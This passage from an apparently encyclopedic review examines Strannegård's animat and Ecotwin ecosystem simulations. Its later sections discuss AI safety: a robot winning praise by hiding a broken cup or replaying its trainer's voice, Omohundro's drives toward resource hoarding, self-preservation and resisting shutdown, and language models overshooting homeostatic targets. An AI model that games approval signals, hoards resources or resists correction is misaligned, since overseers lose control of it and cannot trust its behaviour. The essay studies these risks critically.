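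The first example works only if the food changes quickly. If the change took many generations, mutation could replace green-eaters with red-eaters without any learning. The second example shows a flaw in the 2020 model, in which a reflex can trigger an action but cannot prevent one. A barnacle with a reflex to do nothing could therefore still decide to eat the red food while exploring.

The paper's simulations are small. Three put a frog in worlds much like those of the 2018 sheep. In a fourth, two male and two female sheep had produced several generations by tick 123, and some of their descendants had starved or died of old age. The last began with six sheep, four wolves and ten patches of grass, and sheep and wolves learned to eat and drink during their lives. Strannegård and colleagues did not run the same worlds with evolution or learning switched off, so the simulations don't show how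 much either contributed.

To support their claim of primitive general intelligence, the researchers said the animat could learn simple locomotion, navigation, foraging, language and arithmetic. The evidence for language and arithmetic is thin. In a separate language study, an animat learned to produce speech sounds, to remember sequences of them, and to link the sounds of the word "cold" to its sensor for cold. The researchers had to give it extra variables to store these associations. For arithmetic, a program learned from examples such as 2 · 0 = 0 and 3 · 0 = 0 that x · 0 = 0. It learned other rules the same way and used them to calculate new expressions such as 75 · 3. But that program dates from 2016, before the generic animat, and it relied on a working memory and abstract variables that the 2020 model lacks.

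Strannegård and colleagues wrote that "one and the same design" should learn both to survive and to master areas such as language and mathematics. By that standard, they had not yet shown general intelligence, only that several related programs, some with special additions, could each learn something simple. They were aiming for breadth and acknowledged that the animat usually did worse than specialised programs, but a collection of separate programs cannot demonstrate breadth.

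### Ecotwin replaces the growing memory

In *Evolution and Learning in Artificial Ecosystems* (2018), Strannegård, Xu and colleagues gave three reasons for building artificial ecosystems: to understand nature, to predict the effects of human activity, and to create AI. They called the last their "prime interest", but in the following years the group shifted its attention towards the other two.

Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2021), in *The Ecosystem Path to AGI*, still had both aims. They presented Ecotwin, an ecosystem simulator built on the game engine Unity, and proposed it both for predicting the effects of fishing or forestry and as a "gym" in which evolving populations might develop general intelligence. An animal in Ecotwin has three networks:

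- The reflex network can force an action, block it, or leave the choice open.
- The happiness network turns signals such as energy, oxygen and smells into a single number.
- The policy network chooses actions and learns from changes in happiness.

Only evolution can change the reflex and happiness networks. The policy network learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour.

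This was a major change of direction. The 2018 animat kept a separate estimate for each need and gave priority to the worst-off one, whereas an Ecotwin animal adds to or subtracts from a single happiness score. PPO adjusts the weights of a network with a fixed structure, so the animal no longer grows new nodes as it learns. Strannegård had offered that kind of growth as his alternative to mainstream deep learning, which his group now used. The change let the animals live in three-dimensional landscapes and handle far richer sensory input than a few coloured blocks, but it made their decisions harder to interpret.

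The first Ecotwin study simulated wolves, deer and grass together. In both of its simulations, grass increased first, then deer, then wolves, and the declines followed in the same order. The Lotka–Volterra equations, a mathematical model of predators and prey from the 1920s, produce such cycles without representing any individual animal, so the cycles are little evidence of how intelligent the deer and wolves were. They do show that the animals had learned to feed and hunt well enough to keep the system going.

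Real copepods rise to the surface at night to graze and sink into darker water by day, when predators that hunt by sight could see them. In the second study, simulated copepods learned to do the same after a million steps of training. They also fled from krill and avoided their smell. Strannegård and colleagues say the migration emerged without being programmed. Nobody programmed the movements, but the researchers made the copepods' happiness depend on light as well as energy, which gave them a direct incentive to respond to light. The migration would have been more impressive if it had arisen from hunger and the danger of predators alone.

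The third study tested the barnacle argument in an experiment. Goats lived among green grass that was good for them, yellow grass that was bad but not deadly, and red grass that killed them. Three genes each stopped a goat from eating one colour of grass, and a fourth, "blue" gene did nothing. The gene against red grass came to dominate the population. The gene against yellow grass had no clear advantage over the blue gene, presumably because a goat could learn to avoid yellow grass. Goats with the gene against green grass kept dying out and reappearing by mutation.

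This is the group's clearest demonstration of why an animal might need both reflexes and learning, and Ecotwin's blocking reflexes avoid the flaw in the barnacle example. However, the experimenters included the useful reflex in a short list, so evolution only had to select it, and the published result comes from a single simulation.

### From islands to the Alps

By 2023 the aim had become mainly ecological. In *AI Tool for Exploring How Economic Activities Impact Local Ecosystems*, Strannegård, Engsner and colleagues (2023) used Ecotwin to model Lilla Amundön, a small island on the Swedish west coast. They generated the terrain from real altitude and land cover data, and added hares, foxes, grass and dandelions. They trained the animals in stages, starting with a flat, treeless island that had plenty of food. All the hares shared one neural network and all the foxes another, so no hare could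 learn something the others did not know. Strannegård and colleagues chose reinforcement learning over evolution because modelling nervous systems that evolve together with bodies seemed very hard.

When five simulated hares colonised the island, their population grew quickly and then tended to level off. Adding foxes made the populations fluctuate, and in one run the outcome depended on the shape of the island. Some foxes trapped the northern hares against the sea and wiped them out. They then returned south, where they had already eaten most of the prey, and the foxes died out. A model that tracks only the total numbers of hares and foxes could not describe these events.

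The animals' reward came from changes in this measure of utility:

utility = log(1 + glucose) + log(1 + hydration)

With this formula, high glucose partly compensates for low hydration, although Strannegård and colleagues wrote that it does not. A hare with glucose at its maximum of 5 and hydration at 0.1 has a utility of about 1.89, while a hare with 1.5 of each has about 1.83. The hare that is close to dying of thirst therefore has a higher utility than the one in no immediate danger, which could never happen under the minimum rule of 2018.

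*Agent-based ecosystem modeling with deep reinforcement learning* (Strannegård, Palka and colleagues, 2026, *Ecological Informatics*) presents the most recent model, which covers wolves, chamois (a goat-like mountain animal) and vegetation in the Alps. The animals again learn their behaviour by deep reinforcement learning, so nobody has to write rules for when a chamois should flee or graze. The group validated the model with pattern-oriented modelling, which checks whether a simulation reproduces several natural patterns at the same time. Wolves and chamois coexisted for long periods in several landscapes, their numbers showed predator–prey dynamics, and their behaviour was "qualitatively consistent" with that of the real species. The group then simulated habitat degradation, hunting and heat stress.

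These checks make the model more credible, but they do not show that it can predict what would happen in a real valley. A model may reproduce the patterns of a healthy ecosystem and still be wrong about how the animals would respond to a heatwave. The group's language became more cautious over time. In a 2025 preprint, *Predicting Ecosystem Resilience Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, they compared simulations of ten Alpine ecosystems with field data, called the results realistic, and hoped to support conservation planning. The journal version dropped prediction from its title, and its abstract calls the approach "nascent and experimental".

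Strannegård and colleagues also found that the Alpine model outperformed a hand-crafted one with fixed rules. How much this means depends on how good the rules were. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for predator-prey ecosystem*, a master's thesis that Strannegård supervised, Palak (2026) made a similar comparison in a simpler world of wolves and sheep on a grid. Both species survived for 4,000 steps in 80 per cent of runs with PPO and 20 per cent with hand-coded behaviour. With ten runs of each, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Palak corrected for making four comparisons.

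Palak also tested the idea behind homeostatic agents by comparing a reward for high energy and water with a reward for each step an animal stayed alive. The animals seemed to learn faster when the reward depended on their needs, but Palak trained only five models with each reward, and this difference was not significant either.

### Has anyone tested the fruit-fly goal?

None of these studies tests the fruit-fly goal that Strannegård described to the University of Gothenburg, because none compares an animat with a fruit fly or measures how well an animat adapts to a truly unfamiliar world.

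Palak came closest to producing animals that can cope with an unfamiliar place. After training wolves and sheep on computer-generated maps, Palak moved them to ten maps based on satellite images of Stelvio National Park in Italy. Both species survived for the full 4,000 steps in 80 to 100 per cent of runs, compared with 80 per cent on a generated map. So what the animals had learned still worked when the grass and water were in new places. But the new maps contained the same kinds of grass and water as the old ones, and Palak had frozen the animals' network so they could not learn during the test. The test therefore didn't show whether they could find out which things are food, as a fly in an unfamiliar place may have to.

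The 2018 sheep learned during their own lives, but in worlds with only a few kinds of block. A fair test would require an animat to keep learning after it enters a world where its old habits fail. The barnacle whose green food slowly turns toxic would be a simple test of this kind, but Strannegård and colleagues described that world without reporting a simulation of it.

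## Could an agent that serves its own needs be trained and trusted?

An animat that looks after only its own energy and water does nothing for anyone else. In the 2018 paper, Strannegård and colleagues considered how people could put animats to work, using dogs as a model. People train dogs to guard houses, pull sleds and search for avalanche victims with rewards that dogs already respond to, even though nobody can reprogram a dog or give it commands in a formal language. A trainer could teach an animat in the same way, first in a simulation and then in a robot body.

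### Training by praise and blame

Strannegård and colleagues suggested two ways to train an animat. A trainer could use a need the animat already has, for example by giving it energy when it obeys. Or the designer could add a need that only humans control, whose level rises with verbal praise and falls with blame. The designer would rescale the other needs to give this one priority.

They gave no numbers, but the minimum rule, by which the animat acts for its worst-off need, shows how this would work. Call the new need approval and let it run from 0 to 1. Then compress energy and water so that they run from 0.5 to 1:

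rescaled level = 0.5 + original level / 2

An animat with energy at 0.2 and water at 0.8 now treats them as 0.6 and 0.9. If its approval is 0.4, approval remains the lowest need however hungry the animat gets, because its adjusted energy level cannot fall below 0.5. When approval is above 0.5, energy or water can be the lowest need again. With approval at 0.7, for instance, energy becomes the lowest need when its original level drops below 0.4.

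This gives the trainer a lot of power, but it could also kill the animat. Suppose the trainer goes home and leaves approval at 0.4. The animat first repeats whatever used to earn praise. Once it has learned that this no longer works, eating, drinking and standing still all leave its lowest need at 0.4. The rule therefore doesn't favor eating, and the animat may starve even when it has food. The designer would also have to change the rule that an animat dies when any need reaches 0. Otherwise, the trainer could kill it by scolding it.

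Praise also has to come right after the action it is meant to reward, because the animat credits each change in a need to the action it has just taken. If praise arrives three ticks late, it reinforces whatever the animat is doing by then. Praise has no effect once approval is at 1, so approval has to fall between lessons.

### Winning approval the wrong way

A more serious problem is that the approval need tracks praise, which is only a rough sign that the animat has done what the trainer wanted. If a robot hides a broken cup and the trainer praises it for a tidy kitchen, the learning rule reinforces the hiding. Pestering the trainer or playing a recording of the trainer's voice could satisfy the need just as well. The animat could discover such behavior by chance while exploring and then repeat it, without any planning.

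The 2018 animats had too few actions for such tricks, but a household robot would have many more. Giving approval priority over hunger and thirst would also strengthen the incentive to get praise by any means. Strannegård and colleagues thought simulation combined with human reward and punishment might contribute strongly to alignment, or making an agent's behaviour match what people want. But they conceded that, as with dogs, there was "no guarantee for reliability".

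The comparison with dogs may be too favourable, since people have bred dogs for thousands of years to live with humans. In *Interactive embodied evolution for socially adept Artificial General Creatures* (2024), Godin-Dubois, Weissl and colleagues propose similar breeding for artificial creatures. The creatures would evolve in simulation, and human users would pick the most promising. Engineers would then build some of these as robots from printed parts, and people's experience of living with them would guide the next generation. Godin-Dubois and colleagues compare the process to a much faster domestication, and they argue that trust can grow only through a record of interactions that benefit both sides.

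Such a record would be useful evidence, but selection by users, like praise, favours creatures that seem good to the people judging them. Good behaviour from an artificial pet is also weak evidence about what a more powerful successor would do.

### What would a proof have to cover?

Strannegård and colleagues wanted more assurance than training can give. They argued that an autonomous agent will meet situations nobody predicted, and that its goals may be hard to change once it is operating. Because testing cannot cover every relevant case, designers should ideally prove that the agent always, or never, takes certain actions in certain situations.

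In some experiments by the independent researcher Roland Pihlakas, a learning algorithm did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent (*From homeostasis to resource sharing*, 2024). Someone who tested only a few of the resulting agents could easily have missed the failures.

In 2018 Strannegård and colleagues knew of no efficient way to prove safety properties of neural networks, and they concluded that such networks alone were not yet suitable for controlling autonomous agents. Logic-based systems had a long history of formal verification but were worse at learning. The researchers presented the animat as a way to combine verification with learning, because it learns by adding nodes with a clear logical meaning to a graph. A designer could forbid any change to the graph until a person or program had proved the change safe.

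They did not carry out such a proof, and their decision rule would make one difficult. For example, a designer might want to prove that the sheep living beside a swamp never drinks when it sees green and blue together. The 2018 animat sometimes replaces its chosen action with a random one, which makes any claim about what it "never" does false, even though the sheep can tell so few situations apart that the proof would otherwise look manageable.

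Removing the random actions would not be enough, because the sheep's choices also depend on its Q-values, which can change while the graph stays the same. The sheep could therefore start drinking from the swamp without breaking a rule that restricts only changes to the graph. To prevent this, the designer would have to prove something about every set of Q-values the sheep might learn. Even that proof would cover only what the sheep does when it sees certain colours, not whether those colours reliably indicate poison.

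Waiting for proofs could also endanger the animat. In the experiment with poisonous water, the sheep that could not add the necessary node died about 25 ticks after the other sheep added it, so a proof would have had to arrive within that time.

The group's later animals do not have this readable memory. In Ecotwin, a neural network learns to choose the actions, so the objection from 2018 applies to the group's own simulator. But Ecotwin's reflexes can guarantee that an animal never performs a blocked action, whatever it has learned, although Strannegård and colleagues did not present them as a safety measure. For each action, the reflex network outputs 1 to force it, 0 to allow it or −1 to block it. The program adds 1 to the value for the action that the learned network has chosen, then carries out only actions with a total above 0. A blocked action can reach at most −1 + 1 = 0.

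Learning cannot change the reflexes, and a programmer who writes them by hand can check them. Such reflexes could guarantee that a goat never eats grass that its sensors identify as red, but they could not rule out harm from a series of actions that are each allowed.

Ecologists can reasonably accept weaker guarantees than a robot's owner, because a simulated hare controls nothing outside the computer. If it learns something strange, the likely damage is a misleading forecast. This argument is less convincing for Ecotwin's other proposed use, as a fully automatic "gym" for general intelligence. Evolution there would favour whatever helps an agent survive and reproduce, whether or not it makes the agent safe for people.

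### Do limited needs make an agent safer?

An animat's needs have an upper limit, whereas many arguments about dangerous AI involve an agent that maximises something endlessly. The standard example is a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

In an essay, Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues that such limits make an agent safer. An agent with several limited goals has little reason to take any of them to extremes, and when all of them are satisfied it can rest. Pihlakas suggests penalising deviations from a target in both directions:

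reward = −Σ wᵢ · (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the importance of goal i. If the target is 100 paperclips and the weight is 1, making 98 or 102 costs 4 points, while making 1,000 costs 810,000. This is stricter than the rule for Strannegård's energy need, which stops rewarding the animat at 1 but does not punish it for trying to eat more.

Standard learning algorithms have struggled with goals of this kind. Pihlakas tested three, including the PPO algorithm that Ecotwin uses, on a grid with 25 open squares, training each agent for about a million steps. When more food always meant more points, the best agents scored 19.88, almost the same as a set of hand-written rules at 19.90. In another task, the agent had to avoid both too little food and too much. When the layout of this task changed between episodes, the trained agents scored between −90.68 and −92.35, about the same as random behaviour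 at −90.75, while the hand-written rules scored 8.20.

Language models had a different problem in *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025), which tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini could keep simulated needs near a target for 100 steps, with ten runs for each model. Both mostly succeeded with one need. With two, they often behaved sensibly at first and then drove one need far beyond its target. In the most extreme example, GPT-4o mini kept increasing its consumption until one need was almost 11,000 above a target of 100. In one step near the end of that run, it earned 325 points for consumption and incurred a penalty of more than 100,000.

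The models could see both numbers, and the reward favored stopping. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, but the experiment does not establish the cause. Both are small models from 2024, and the result may not hold for current ones. The two sets of experiments show that an agent with a limited goal can still behave without moderation, because it has to learn to pursue that goal properly, but neither set shows that limited goals are a bad idea.

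### When survival is the goal

Even if an agent's needs are limited, self-preservation remains a more basic concern. Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to their goals unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. This is because staying intact and having resources help with almost any goal. For example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips can make more of them if nobody switches it off.

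The argument is shorter for an animat, because survival is already its goal. Strannegård and colleagues designed its learning and decision rules with long-term vitality as "the one and only goal", and they wanted it to keep its needs satisfied for as long as possible. Each need can be fully satisfied, but there is no limit on how long the agent should keep it that way, so an agent that is completely satisfied today can still have a reason to hoard. Suppose an agent has full stores, and its food supply has a 1 per cent chance of failing for good each year. The supply then has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. If the agent can cut the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent by seizing more land, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

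Pihlakas acknowledges that a need satisfied for a day may return the next day, so it has no limit over time, and that the pursuit of money or of protection against future risks may have no natural limit either. Pihlakas also warns that a need that can't be satisfied can take up all of an agent's attention. The animat with the absent trainer is an example, since the minimum rule keeps it seeking approval while its other needs run down.

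The existing animats are too short-sighted to hoard. If the discount rate in their learning rule is 0.5, a reward ten ticks away counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one. Their short-sightedness makes them safer but unable to prepare for winter. An animat with general intelligence would have to look much further ahead, and the foresight that let it store food could also lead it to take food from others or guard its power supply.

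Resistance to being switched off would also require foresight. The 2018 animat cannot learn from a permanent shutdown, because it never reads its needs afterwards. Nor can it learn from a pause, because its needs are the same when the program resumes. But an agent that could predict a permanent shutdown and valued its future vitality would have a reason to prevent it.

Pihlakas argues that a homeostatic agent should accept correction more easily, because it would assume that its targets may change and would have no strong reason to resist new ones once its needs were met. The assumption that targets may change is a separate design choice, since an agent can have limited needs without expecting them to change. Pihlakas also proposes a need to be agreeable and to avoid harming the human operators. This resembles Strannegård's approval need and would raise the same question of how the agent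 learns to satisfy it. Pihlakas plans experiments on whether agents let others change their objectives, but the published benchmarks do not test this.

### Public remarks on AI's future

In the 2023 interview with the University of Gothenburg, Strannegård said he sometimes felt "a certain concern" about being seen as an expert who could comment on all sorts of things, including the future with AI. He said AGI-23, the Stockholm conference he was helping to organise, had received a record number of contributions, and he hoped it would give a lot of space to ethical issues and the debate about large language models.

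The same year, the article *AI* in the university's magazine, GU Journal, covered the dispute over extinction risk, regulation and a pause in AI training, but it does not quote Strannegård.
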